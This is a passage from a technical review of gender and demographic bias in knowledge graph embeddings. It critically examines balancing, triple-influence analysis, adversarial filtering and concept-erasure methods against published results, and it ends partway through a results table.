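This may be partly because the test looks only at the top of a ranking, where a small difference in average score has a large effect. Suppose the model picks its 100 politicians from the 644 men and 331 women in the balanced Wikidata extract. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the women's average is half a standard deviation higher, women will make up 55% of the top 100, although they are only 34% of the politicians. The way Radstok and colleagues chose the women could produce such a difference. They added women whose facts fitted the graph well, but the men already in the graph had not been chosen that way. Adding women at random would show whether this matters.

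TransE and DistMult learned from the same balanced graph, but women made up 92% of the people TransE predicted to be footballers and 50% of those DistMult predicted. Among DBpedia's officeholders, the figures were 84% and 53%. These differences must come from the score function or the training.

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the bias comes from the data. Radstok and colleagues had stated in advance that a bias in both the original and the balanced graph would mean either that the models are inherently biased or that they pick up a pattern in the data that the counts miss. They found a bias in both graphs. They also conclude that balancing improved the models' predictions overall, but they measured only the shares of men and women, not MRR.

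There is recent evidence from social networks that patterns beyond the counts affect fairness. Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, generated 1,024 artificial networks for each of three settings, modelled on political blogs, Facebook friendships and scientific co-authorship. Homophily, the tendency of people to link within their own group, had the strongest effect on the fairness of standard link predictors. After controlling for it, they found that demographic parity still depended on other features, such as which group has the best-connected people, but equal opportunity had no such stable relationship. The networks have two groups and one kind of link, so the result may not carry over to a knowledge graph with hundreds of relations.

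### One graph, several models

Two results described above suggest that the bias comes from the data. Keidar and colleagues found the same ranking of sensitive relations by classifier score for all four embedding models, and the four models that Das and Soni tested grouped countries in broadly similar ways.

*Diversity matters* (2023) is the main evidence on the other side. The study ranked occupations by gender bias in the graph and again by gender bias in the embeddings, separately for each of 13 countries and regions. For the graph it used a measure that Bourli and Pitoura had proposed in 2020:

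θ = (men in the occupation / all men) − (women in the occupation / all women).

It measured bias in the embeddings with the one-step measure from Fisher and colleagues. It then took the 20 occupations with the strongest bias in the graph and found their ranks in the embeddings. The "rank deviation" is the average of 1/r₁ − 1/r₂ over these 20 occupations, where r₁ is an occupation's rank in the graph and r₂ is its rank in the embeddings. The last column below adds the rank deviation expected if the embedding ranking were random.

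| Place | Occupations | TransE, male | TransE, female | ComplEx, male | ComplEx, female | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| India | 430 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Germany | 1,183 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| United States | 1,886 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The deviation can't exceed 0.18, because that is the average of 1/r₁ over ranks 1 to 20. Many of the values are close to this limit, so the two rankings agree barely better than chance. The lower values come from a few occupations at most. Germany's 0.09, for instance, requires only that three of the 20 occupations rank first, second and fourth in the embeddings.

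The study concludes that training changed the bias in the data. But the two measures would rank occupations differently even if training had changed nothing, because θ depends on the size of an occupation. If 10% of men and 6% of women are politicians, θ is 0.04. If 0.2% of men and no women are admirals, θ is 0.002, although every admiral is a man. The most male occupations in the graph by θ were large ones, such as footballer and politician, while TransE's list included climber and referee. The study also trained its embeddings on all 13 places together but counted the graph's bias in each place separately.

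Differences between the models are better evidence, since the same measure applies to each. The top lists from TransE and ComplEx hardly overlapped, and the list from a third model, DistMult, differed from both. However, DistMult's list may differ mainly because it had learned the graph poorly. Its MRR was 0.23 when it ranked each right answer against only 50 false ones, compared with 0.68 for TransE and 0.77 for ComplEx. The results suggest that the choice of model affects which occupations look biased. They don't show that training amplifies bias, because two lists can differ without either being more biased than the graph.

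Models trained on one collection of facts and then applied to another can also bring in bias from outside the target graph. *Pre-training and Diagnosing Knowledge Base Completion Models* (2024) tested three such architectures by swapping men's and women's names in questions about occupations. The models were right more often when the name matched the gender stereotype for the occupation. Giving them additional relevant facts helped only moderately, so correcting the target graph may not be enough for these models.

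### Tracing a biased score to individual triples

Du and colleagues asked in 2022 which facts in the graph produce a given bias. They first measured the bias for a whole occupation. For each person in the graph who has the occupation, they calculated TransE's error, the squared distance by which it misses the person's occupation triple. The group bias is the average error for women minus the average error for men, so a positive score means that the model fits the men better. In the toy graph, Ana's error for engineer is 1.25 and Ben's is 0.05, so the group bias for engineer would be 1.20 if every female engineer had Ana's error and every male engineer had Ben's.

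Some results for FB5M:

| Occupation | Men | Women | Group bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 3,110 | 78 | 0.0865 |
| Engineer | 3,761 | 113 | 0.0626 |
| Singer | 17,260 | 13,155 | 0.0146 |
| Animator | 1,342 | 235 | −0.0170 |
| Model | 1,595 | 5,876 | −0.0311 |
| Nurse | 36 | 466 | −0.0977 |

Animator is an exception, because its score leans female even though male animators outnumber female ones 5.7 to 1. Du and colleagues took this as a sign that the gender ratio isn't the only cause of bias.

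Some algebra narrows down what else could be involved. Let h̄ be the average vector of the women (F) or men (M) in an occupation, and let V be the average squared distance of the group's members from that average. With q for the profession relation and o for the occupation, the group bias is

‖h̄_F + q − o‖² − ‖h̄_M + q − o‖² + V_F − V_M.

If training left o exactly at the average position of the people in the occupation, shifted by q, the first two terms would reduce to (1 − 2p)D², where p is the share of women and D is the distance between the two group averages. This part is positive whenever men are the majority, and for animators, 15% of whom are women, it is 0.70 × D². The animators' negative score must therefore come from the effect of the false triples on o or from male animators being more scattered than female ones.

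Vectors can be more scattered for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. Du and colleagues suggest that a person with many links is harder to fit, because one vector has to satisfy many facts at once. If male animators have more links than female ones, perhaps because the graph lists more of their films, their errors will be larger and the score will lean female. Popularity bias would then look like gender bias. Comparing the number of links for the men and the women would test this.

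#### Estimating the effect of one triple

To find which triples produce a score, Du and colleagues again used influence functions. Deleting each of the 22 million triples in turn and retraining would take some 1,700 years, at 40 minutes a run. The estimate has three steps:

1. Work out how strongly, and in which direction, the triple pulls on the vectors of its entities during training.
2. Divide by how firmly the other triples hold those vectors in place, which depends mainly on each entity's number of links. The result is how far the vectors would drift if the triple were gone.
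3. Calculate how much that drift would change the group bias.

The approximation gives a triple influence only if it is within two steps of the occupation in the graph. Occupation triples had the most influence. For singers, they made up 74% of the top 1% of triples whose removal would make the score more male, and 78% of the top 1% whose removal would make it more female. Usually, removing a triple about a woman made the score more male, and removing one about a man made it more female. Triples about people with many links had almost no influence.

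These results support the view that the data cause the bias, at least for TransE, because the score depends mainly on who appears in the graph as a singer. They also suggest that deleting only the gender triples would leave most of the influential facts in place.

Du and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining the model. For several occupations, they deleted the 500 most influential triples, then 1,000, and so on up to 5,000, retraining each time. The estimated and actual scores had a correlation above 0.95 in every case. But each step deletes more triples of the same kind, so both sets of scores move steadily in one direction, which makes a high correlation easy to get. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the sizes of the changes match, and the plots indicate that they don't. For actors, the estimates add up to a drop of about 0.04, while the score actually fell by less than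 0.01. The method therefore seems reliable for finding influential triples but not for predicting how much deleting them will lower the score.

In the census comparison, the group measure had a correlation of 0.668, not meaningfully higher than the individual measure's 0.61. The two measures agreed less with each other. The individual scores, averaged for each occupation, had a correlation of only 0.27 with the group scores, or 0.50 if men and women counted equally. An occupation can therefore look more biased by one measure than by the other, even with the same graph and model.

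### Adding invented people or deleting facts

Du and colleagues tried two remedies based on these findings, which they presented as illustrations, not as the best available methods. The first was to add dummy people to the data and retrain the model. For an occupation with more men than women, they added dummy women numbering half the difference, up to 10,000, and gave each one only a gender and the occupation. For occupations with more women, they added dummy men.

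| Occupation | Group bias before | Group bias after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | 0.0730 | 0.0432 | 41% |
| Physicist | 0.0216 | 0.0022 | 90% |
| Actor | −0.0767 | −0.0653 | 15% |
| Nurse | −0.0980 | −0.0916 | 7% |

The score for nurse hardly changed, although this rule would have added 215 dummy men, six times the number of real men. If the score depended only on the gender ratio, it would have fallen by about two thirds. A dummy with two facts is a poor substitute for a real person, whose name, birthplace, awards and employers also shape the vector.

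The second remedy was to delete the triples that most influenced the score. Deleting 5,000 of them, about 0.02% of the graph, brought the score for mathematician from roughly 0.03 to around zero and about halved the score for lawyer. Deleting 5,000 random triples had almost no effect.

But a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model is more accurate for women. The group bias is the women's error minus the men's, so it falls if the model gets worse at fitting the men. Deleting (Ben, profession, engineer) has that effect, because training no longer pulls Ben's vector towards engineer. It also lets the engineer vector drift towards the women's vectors, which reduces the women's error. Du and colleagues report only the difference between the two errors, and no accuracy after either remedy, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from a lower error for women.

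Balancing the training data has also had mixed results in related work. Kraft and Usbeck describe a 2020 experiment on software that extracts facts from text. Removing some of the training examples about men reduced gender bias without a loss of accuracy, but adding artificial examples about women did not.

#### What this does to a reference source

None of these remedies requires editing the published graph, because researchers can train on a modified private copy. This protects readers who look up a fact, but the model's predictions can still end up in the published graph.

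Invented people are the more obvious danger. For engineers, the rule above would add 1,824 women to the 113 real ones. Counting them would put women at 34% of the engineers in the graph, when the true figure is 3%. The invented people would also be candidates in link prediction, so a search for likely engineers could return them unless the developer filtered them out. Wikidata lets editors attach a source to each statement, but no source could exist for statements about invented people.

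Errors in a graph can spread quickly. In July 2018, Google's and Apple's search assistants told users for several days that the comic-book writer Stan Lee had died. Radstok and colleagues trace the mistake to Wikidata, where an automated script had probably introduced it.

Deleting true facts does damage that is harder to notice. The most influential triples belong to people with few links, so the method tends to delete the occupations of little-known people, for whom occupation may be one of the few recorded facts. If the altered copy were then used to fill gaps in the graph, the model would have to predict facts that editors had already supplied. To reduce a male-leaning score, the method mostly deletes facts about men, so most of the lost information would be about little-known men.

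Adding entries for real women, as Radstok and colleagues did, is the only one of these remedies that could improve the knowledge graph as a reference source. Kraft and Usbeck recommend doing this in the public graph, through events such as Art+Feminism's, where new volunteers write entries. But this can't balance every occupation. There have been no female US presidents to add, and a graph with equal numbers of male and female engineers would have to leave out most of the men.

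## Embeddings from which a sensitive attribute cannot be predicted

Researchers can change the people's vectors, rather than the graph, until the vectors carry no information about the sensitive attribute. If nobody can work out Ana's gender from her vector, no prediction that uses only her vector can depend on her gender. Such a vector is a neutral embedding.

### Neutrality as zero mutual information

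In *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, Bose and Hamilton (2019) imagine a film site with a button that reads "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies". A user who presses it expects the same recommendations whatever their gender, so the score of every film should be independent of gender. Enforcing this for each film is impractical because a site may have millions of possible links to score. Bose and Hamilton therefore require the user's vector, which is used to compute every score, to be independent of gender.

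Let z be the vector of a randomly chosen person and a that person's gender. The mutual information between them is

I(z; a) = H(a) − H(a | z).

H(a), the entropy of gender, measures the uncertainty about a person's gender before the vector z is known, and H(a | z) is the average uncertainty that remains once z is known. In a graph where 77% of the people are men, H(a) is 0.78 bits. The vectors are neutral if I(z; a) = 0, which happens exactly when z has the same distribution for women as for men.

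Demographic parity follows in one step. Take any score s(z) that depends on the person only through z, such as the TransE score for (person, profession, engineer), and any threshold c. Let A be the set of vectors that score above c. Then

P(s(z) > c | woman) = P(z in A | woman) = P(z in A | man) = P(s(z) > c | man).

The middle equality is the definition of neutrality, and the other two restate the definition of A. The argument works for every occupation, threshold and score function, and for any classifier trained on the vectors later. It fails if the predictor has another source of information about the person. SimKGC, for example, also uses a text description, which might contain the word "actress". TransD, a variant of TransE, learns two vectors for each entity, so their combination has to be neutral.

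The converse is false, because a model can satisfy demographic parity with vectors that reveal gender. If engineer moves to (0, 1) and nurse to (0, 0.9) in the toy graph, Ana and Ben both score 0.8 for engineer and 0.72 for nurse, although her first coordinate is still −0.6 and his is still 0.6. Their scores match only because both occupations have 0 in that coordinate. If a developer adds another occupation at (0.5, 1), Ana and Ben will again score differently for it.

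The definition also has to refer to a population, not a fixed list of people. Everyone in a trained graph has a different vector, so a lookup table could return each person's gender, and the mutual information over that list would be as high as possible. Researchers should therefore test a probe on people it hasn't seen, to find out whether the vectors reveal anything about the gender of people outside the table.

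Neutral vectors also make it impossible to predict a missing gender, religion or nationality. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues considered this a minor drawback because graphs often record these facts already and predicting them is likely to be controversial.

### Neutral to gender and neutral to ethnicity

An embedding can be neutral to gender and to ethnicity separately and still reveal their combination. Suppose a graph contains 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women, and a model predicts that 20 of the white men and 20 of the Black women are engineers. These are 10% of each gender and 10% of each ethnicity, so demographic parity holds for each attribute, but the model predicts that none of the white women or Black men are engineers.

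A single coordinate can carry information about the combination of gender and ethnicity without revealing either one. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and the coordinate is 1 for white men and Black women and −1 for everyone else. Half of each gender and half of each ethnicity then has the value 1, so the coordinate doesn't help predict either attribute alone. Ruling this out requires zero mutual information between the vector and the pair (gender, ethnicity). Bose and Hamilton acknowledge in a footnote that their separate conditions don't guarantee fairness for such subgroups.

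The stronger condition is hard to check in a real graph, because dividing a small ethnic group by gender and then by nationality soon leaves too few people to train a probe on.

### Why deleting the gender triples is not enough

The simplest way to hide gender would be to delete every gender triple before training. Fisher and colleagues tried this in 2020 on FB15K, also deleting the triples for religion, ethnicity and nationality. They trained TransE on the rest, then trained a probe, a neural network with one hidden layer of 300 units, to predict each attribute from a person's vector. The last row of the table below shows how much of the probe's advantage over always guessing the most common answer remained after the deletion.

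| Probe accuracy | Gender | Religion | Ethnicity | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 0.767 | 0.292 | 0.142 | 0.594 |
| Trained on all triples | 0.990 | 0.552 | 0.534 | 0.799 |
| Trained without the sensitive triples | 0.853 | 0.402 | 0.420 | 0.690 |
| Share of the advantage that survived | 39% | 42% | 71% | 47% |

The remaining information must come from other relations. The languages a person speaks are evidence of their nationality, and many occupations in the graph are mostly male or mostly female. Training on (Ana, profession, nurse) moves Ana's vector towards nurse, and so towards the other nurses, most of whom are women. Fisher and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not test which relations were responsible. Arduini and colleagues also found in 2020 that DBpedia vectors still captured gender after they had removed the gender relations.

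Even the model's predictions can reveal gender. Hayder (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, trained a RotatE model to recommend films and then tried to infer users' gender from the recommendations. The attacker, a second and smaller RotatE model, had no access to the recommender's vectors. From ten recommended films it got the gender right for 71% of users on both Yahoo Movies and MovieLens, compared with 51% and 52% when the lists were random. Hayder compares these figures with a chance level of about 50%, which is too low a baseline if most of the test users were men, as most MovieLens users are, because always guessing "male" would then do much better than 50%. The random lists are a better control, and the attacker's higher accuracy on the real lists shows that the choice of films carries information about gender.

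Hayder then replaced seven of the ten films with random ones. The attacker's accuracy fell to 66% on Yahoo Movies and 57% on MovieLens, while the lists kept 55% and 67% of their total score. A site that refuses to answer the query (user, gender, ?) therefore gives users little protection if it still shows their recommendations.

Changing the graph before training can still make predictions fairer, and methods of this kind often improved fairness scores in Sasaki's 2025 benchmark of graph neural networks on knowledge graphs. But those scores measure only the predictions, and the toy example shows that fairer predictions don't imply neutral vectors.

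### Filters trained against an adversary

Bose and Hamilton remove the information actively, during training. Different users may want to hide different attributes, so they designed one model that can hide any combination of them. It works as follows:

1. An ordinary embedding model gives each person u a vector z.
2. Each sensitive attribute k has its own filter fₖ, a small neural network that turns z into another vector of the same length.
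3. At each training step, the method draws a random set S of attributes to hide, including each one with probability one half.
4. It averages the outputs of the chosen filters: C(u, S) = (1/|S|) Σ fₖ(z), summed over the attributes in S.
5. Each attribute also has an adversary Dₖ, a network that estimates from this average how likely each value of the attribute is.
6. The loss is L = L_edge + λ Σ log Dₖ(C(u, S), aₖ), where L_edge is the usual link prediction loss, aₖ is the person's true value and λ is a weight, set to 1,000. The loss goes up when an adversary gives the true value a high probability.
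7. Training alternates. One update changes the embeddings and filters to lower L, and then five updates change the adversaries to raise it.

(The published formula adds up the logarithms for every possible value of the attribute. Taken literally, that would make an even split the adversary's best answer for any vector, so Bose and Hamilton must mean only the true value.)

They also state a theorem for a single binary attribute. If the networks have enough capacity, the adversary responds optimally, and the encoder minimises the loss, then I(z; a) goes to 0 as λ goes to infinity, where z is now the filtered vector. The optimal adversary outputs the true probability of each gender given the vector, so its average log score is −H(a | z), which equals I(z; a) − H(a). Since H(a) is fixed, the encoder in effect minimises L_edge + λ I(z; a), and a large λ makes the second term dominate.

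In practice λ is finite, and an adversary that gets five updates at a time won't reach its optimum. Its log score is therefore lower than the best adversary's, so the penalty understates how much information remains. Bose and Hamilton note that the theorem also permits a useless solution, because giving everyone the same vector makes the mutual information zero.

The theorem also does not cover the averaging step. Suppose the gender filter kept only a coordinate for ethnicity and the ethnicity filter kept only a coordinate for gender. Each output would satisfy its own condition, but the average would reveal both attributes. The adversaries take the average as input, so training penalises this leakage, but the averaged vectors still leaked sensitive information in Fisher and colleagues' 2020 rerun of the method.

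#### Results on Freebase

After training, Bose and Hamilton froze the model and trained a new probe for each attribute, with the same capacity as the adversary. They measured leakage by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random entity with the attribute higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Their experiment on FB15K-237 used TransD with vectors of only 20 numbers. The middle column below shows results for a separate model and adversary for each attribute, and the last column shows results for the combined method.

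| | No adversary | Separate adversaries | Combined filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute 0, AUC | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Attribute 1, AUC | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Attribute 2, AUC | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Mean rank of the right answer | 285 | 320 | 542 |

Even the combined filters left an AUC of about 0.8, preserving well over half of the original advantage over guessing. They removed only slightly more of that advantage than the separate adversaries did, yet they worsened the right answer's average rank by 90% relative to no adversary, compared with 12% for the separate adversaries.

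These figures are weak evidence about social bias, because the "sensitive" attributes were artificial. Bose and Hamilton used the three most common type labels in the dataset, such as "award nominee". An entity's type largely determines which relations it can have, so hiding it was bound to damage link prediction. Gender matters for far fewer relations, so removing it should damage link prediction less.

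#### Results on films and Reddit

The MovieLens experiment is closer to the intended use. The graph links 6,040 users to films through about a million ratings, and the sensitive attributes are the users' gender, age and occupation. Leakage for age and occupation is the share of users whose attribute the probe predicted correctly.

| Attribute | No adversary | Adversary for this attribute only | All three filters | Most common answer |
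|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (AUC) | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.511 | 0.5 |
| Age | 0.412 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.367 |
| Occupation | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.121 | 0.126 |

The filters hid gender almost completely from this probe. The unfiltered embeddings contained little occupation information to remove. For age, the probe did worse than always giving the most common answer. An effective probe would at least match that baseline, so the low figure may partly reflect a poor probe. An adversary for age also cut the gender AUC to 0.541, nearly as far as gender's own adversary did, probably because the attributes are correlated among these users.

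With all three filters, the root mean squared error of the predicted ratings rose from 0.865 to 1.01. This is a 17% increase, although Bose and Hamilton describe the loss of accuracy on MovieLens and Reddit as roughly 10%. But the gap between the average ratings predicted for men and for women, measured film by film, shrank sharply, as expected from the proof of demographic parity.

Reddit users have no public profiles, so the attributes for that dataset were whether a user had commented in each of ten large communities. The filters again removed nearly all of the information, though separate adversaries did better than the combined method. To test whether the filters work in new combinations, Bose and Hamilton left 10% of the possible combinations out of training. The AUC for those differed by only 0.025 from the AUC for the combinations used in training, so the filters can hide a set of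 attributes they never had to hide together before. Showing that the vectors also hide the subgroups in the engineer example would require a probe for the joint attribute.

### Filtering vectors after training

Arduini and colleagues proposed a method in 2020 that works on finished embeddings. Their Filtering Adversarial Network, or FAN, has one filter F and one adversary D, and its loss for a person's vector h with gender y (0 or 1) is

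λ‖F(h) − h‖² + y log D(F(h)) + (1 − y) log(1 − D(F(h))),

averaged over people. The filter lowers this quantity and the adversary raises it. The first term keeps the filtered vector close to the original, and the other two reward the adversary for recognising gender. Here λ weights preservation, so a smaller λ puts more emphasis on removing gender, the reverse of its role in Bose and Hamilton's loss.

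FAN works with any embedding model and needs only the people's vectors, not the triples. Its drawback is that the reconstruction term gives every coordinate equal weight, whereas a link prediction loss protects the information the model needs to predict facts.

Arduini and colleagues spent most of their effort preparing the data. They collected about 10 million DBpedia triples on people from the United States, but half came from a few relations, such as links between Wikipedia pages, and the resulting vectors were poor. Removing those relations and the rarest ones left 2 million triples with inconsistent names. For instance, four different relations expressed a person's occupation, and one entity listed as a person was a submarine. They then cleaned 11 relations by hand, which left about 200,000 triples and 44 occupations.

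They started with a filter that reproduced its input, then trained it against the adversary, with five adversary steps for each filter step. They then used two new classifiers to predict gender and occupation from the filtered vectors. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy for each embedding model and training length in epochs (passes through the data).

| Embedding model | Gender, unfiltered | Gender, λ = 0.5 | Gender, λ = 0.05 | Occupation, unfiltered | Occupation, λ = 0.5 | Occupation, λ = 0.05 |
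|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransH, 834 epochs | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| TransH, 999 epochs | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| TransD, 834 epochs | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| TransD, 912 epochs | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Gender accuracy fell from about 0.67 to about 0.5, both for people with many links and for those with few. Occupation prediction did not suffer with TransH but lost 5 to 8 points with TransD, although Arduini and colleagues say that it was not hurt. The gender figures are also noisy. An accuracy of 0.44 is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and if chance alone can lower the result that much, it can also make a true accuracy of 0.55 look like 0.5.

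Comparing how often the occupation classifier predicts each occupation for men and for women would provide a second check, without a gender probe. If the filtered vectors were neutral, those shares would have to be equal. Arduini and colleagues measured usefulness only by occupation accuracy, so the effect of FAN on link prediction is unknown.

### What a failed probe proves

Embeddings still contain information about a sensitive attribute if a classifier can use them to predict it better than chance for people outside its training data. Chance-level accuracy doesn't show that the information is gone, because another type of classifier or more training data might recover it.

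An adversary's failure during training is particularly weak evidence that an attribute has been removed. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained neural networks to judge a tweet's sentiment or detect whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to recover the author's race (inferred from dialect), gender or age. The adversary's accuracy was around 50%, which was chance in their balanced data. They then trained a new probe, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the finished vectors.

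| Task and hidden attribute | Probe accuracy without adversarial training | Probe accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training seemed to have worked every time, but it had removed hardly any information about gender and age. On 166,000 tweets not used in training, the first figure after adversarial training rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. The adversary has to learn from vectors that keep changing to defeat it, while a new probe is trained on fixed vectors. Bose and Hamilton trained new probes, as did Arduini and colleagues, which avoids the mistake of judging removal by the adversary's performance.

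The amount of leakage detected also depends on the type of probe. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) removed dialect from vectors of tweets, then tried to predict it with several classifiers. Always guessing the most common dialect was right 50.1% of the time. A four-layer neural network reached 52.9%, but a nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up the most similar vectors, reached 57.3%. Using only the network would have missed most of the leakage.

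Any test can miss leakage when the sample is small. Simai and colleagues also ran a statistical test of independence on 20 separate samples of the same data. Independent data should fail the test about once in 20 samples. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the filtered vectors never failed. They failed 4 times with 2,000 tweets and 13 times with 5,000. Many knowledge graph experiments are small by this standard, including Radstok and colleagues' experiment on fewer than 6,000 people from Wikidata.

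Accuracy can also miss information that a perfect probe has found, if one group is much larger than the other. Suppose the vectors divide the people in a graph into two equal halves, one 98% men and the other 56% men. The best guess is still "male" for everyone, so the probe is right 77% of the time, the same as it would be without the vectors. Its AUC, however, would be about 0.80, because the vectors contain a great deal of information about gender. A probe's accuracy should therefore be reported with its AUC or log loss whenever the groups are unequal in size, as they are in every graph discussed here.

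### Guarantees against whole classes of probes

A mathematical guarantee removes the need to test one probe after another. *LEACE* (2023) gives one for linear probes, which predict an attribute from a weighted sum of the coordinates. It proves that if every group has the same average vector, no linear probe can do better than giving everyone the same prediction, under any convex loss (the usual kind, including log loss). The proof replaces each person's vector with their group's average, which can't increase a linear probe's expected loss. If the averages are equal, everyone now has the same vector, so the probe gives everyone the same prediction. The method makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible.

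Equal averages are a much weaker condition than neutrality. Suppose half the men are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while half the women are at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so every linear probe fails to predict gender. But a nonlinear probe can predict it by multiplying the two coordinates, which gives 1 for every man and −1 for every woman.

Demographic parity can fail as well, even with a simple dot-product score. If an occupation's vector is (1, 1), the men score 2 or −2 and the women all score 0. A model that predicts the occupation for everyone who scores above 1 picks half the men and no women. Both groups have the same average score, but link prediction depends on who ranks highest.

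The guarantee also covers only the data used to calculate the averages. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear probe is certain to perform at chance on those data, so this result is no evidence that the attribute cannot be predicted for new people.

Removing information that nonlinear probes can use is harder. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls it "largely an open problem". Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods on text vectors and found that a nonlinear probe still beat chance by 8 to 14 points after the best of them. Their method, Obliviator, lowers a statistic called HSIC, which is zero only if the vector and the attribute are independent. It brought their probes down to chance but reduced accuracy on other tasks. The loss was larger when the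 training data were more skewed, for example when 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The gender skew among engineers in Wikidata is greater than this, since 96% of them are men.

Simai and colleagues kept more of the useful information than Obliviator did. On short biographies, with gender prediction close to chance, a classifier predicted the person's profession from the method's vectors with 74% accuracy, compared with 56% to 61% from Obliviator's and about 80% from the originals. Their model compresses a vector into a code and rebuilds the original from the code plus the person's gender. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the code is independent of gender, no probe can predict gender from the code better than chance, and the code keeps all the other information in the vector.

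That proof assumes that everything else about a person is independent of gender, but occupations in a knowledge graph are not. Simai and colleagues broke the assumption in a simulation by tying one of three hidden factors to the attribute. The code still hid the attribute but gradually lost that factor.

#### Hiding gender among all people or among engineers

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable, even for linear probes. Gender could be hidden among all people, or only among people with the same occupation. Suppose a method achieves both, so that male and female engineers have the same average vector m₁ and everyone else, male or female, has the average m₀. If a share p of one gender are engineers, that gender's average vector is

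m₀ + p(m₁ − m₀).

Men and women have the same average only if p is the same for both or m₁ equals m₀. So if a larger share of men than women are engineers, a method that hides gender in both senses leaves no linear signal about who is an engineer.

For example, suppose one coordinate is 1 for engineers and 0 for everyone else, and 20% of men and 5% of women are engineers. The coordinate averages 0.20 for men and 0.05 for women. One way to equalise the averages is to add 0.15 to every woman's coordinate. Female engineers are then at 1.15 and male engineers at 1, so anyone who knows that Ana is an engineer can read her gender from her vector.

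He and colleagues confirmed the pattern with image vectors, testing 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. After LEACE equalised the overall averages, the hidden attribute was still detectable among people who shared the other one. The gap between the two kinds of test widened as the attributes became more strongly associated. A variant of LEACE that equalises the averages within each group recovered most of the lost accuracy on chest X-rays. It can't hide what the task label itself reveals, so a vector that shows someone is a nurse would still suggest that the person is a woman.

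None of this recent work appears to have tested knowledge graph embeddings. The group-by-group variant would be hard to apply to them because a graph can have thousands of occupations, many with too few women to give a reliable average.

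## Training neutral embeddings and restoring attributes where they are allowed

Adversarial filters add neural networks to the embedding model, which makes training slower. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues used the model's own score function as the adversary instead. If (Ana, gender, female) scores higher than (Ana, gender, male), the vectors encode that Ana is a woman. Their method trains each person's vector until these two scores are equal. It then restores the attribute for facts that are allowed to depend on it, such as whether someone is a nun.

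### A loss that evens out the scores

The method keeps the gender triples in the training data. The model needs them to learn vectors for the gender relation, "male" and "female" that can recognise gender in a person's vector. The procedure is:

1. Train on the triples with the usual loss.
2. For each person, score the gender triple with each of the attribute's most common values. For gender these are male and female.
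3. Turn the scores into probabilities pᵢ with the softmax function.
4. Compare them with a uniform target, which gives each of the k values a probability of 1/k. The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, here Σᵢ (1/k) ln((1/k)/pᵢ).
5. Adjust the person's vector to reduce this divergence, keeping all other vectors fixed.
6. Multiply the KL loss by a weight w and add it to the usual loss. Religion, ethnicity and nationality each have their own KL loss and weight.

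Without the restriction in step 5, the model could equalise the scores by moving "male" and "female" to the same point, which would leave Ana's vector unchanged.

In the toy graph, Ana scores 0.7 for female and −0.5 for male, which gives probabilities of about 0.77 and 0.23 and a KL loss of about 0.17. The gradient of the loss is each value's vector times the amount by which its probability exceeds the target, added up:

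(0.77 − 0.5)f + (0.23 − 0.5)m = 0.27(f − m) = (−0.54, 0).

Training moves Ana to the right, against the gradient, and Ben to the left. Both stop when their first coordinate reaches 0, where each scores 0.1 for both genders. Adding the profession relation puts both at (0, 0.8), so each scores 0.8 for both engineer and nurse. Before training, Ana scored 0.5 for engineer and 1.04 for nurse.

Any target would hide gender if it were the same for everyone, but the choice of target affects the predictions. Suppose the target were 77% male and 23% female, roughly the split in the graph. Everyone would then end up at about 0.6 on the first coordinate, where Ben started. Nobody could tell Ana from Ben, but if the occupation vectors did not change, both would score 1.1 for engineer and 0.56 for nurse, so the model would treat everyone as a man. A uniform target avoids this.

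### Choosing the weight

The two losses often pull in opposite directions. Take a woman whose only occupation triple says that she is a nurse, and suppose training always uses engineer as the false answer. The usual loss pushes her left, towards nurse, and the KL loss pushes her back. She settles where the two forces balance:

| Weight on the KL loss | First coordinate | Gap between her two gender scores |
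|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| 10 | −0.044 | 0.09 |
| 100 | −0.0045 | 0.009 |

A man with the same occupation triple would end up with the same vector, so the vector retains only a trace of the occupation, which is itself evidence of gender. A classifier may still be able to detect a small trace, since it can multiply the coordinate by 1,000. The trace becomes hard to detect only if other differences between people are much larger.

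Fisher and colleagues tried four weights on FB15K. The untreated model had an MRR of 0.680.

| Weight | MRR, KL loss only | MRR, KL loss and attribute vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.673 | 0.675 |
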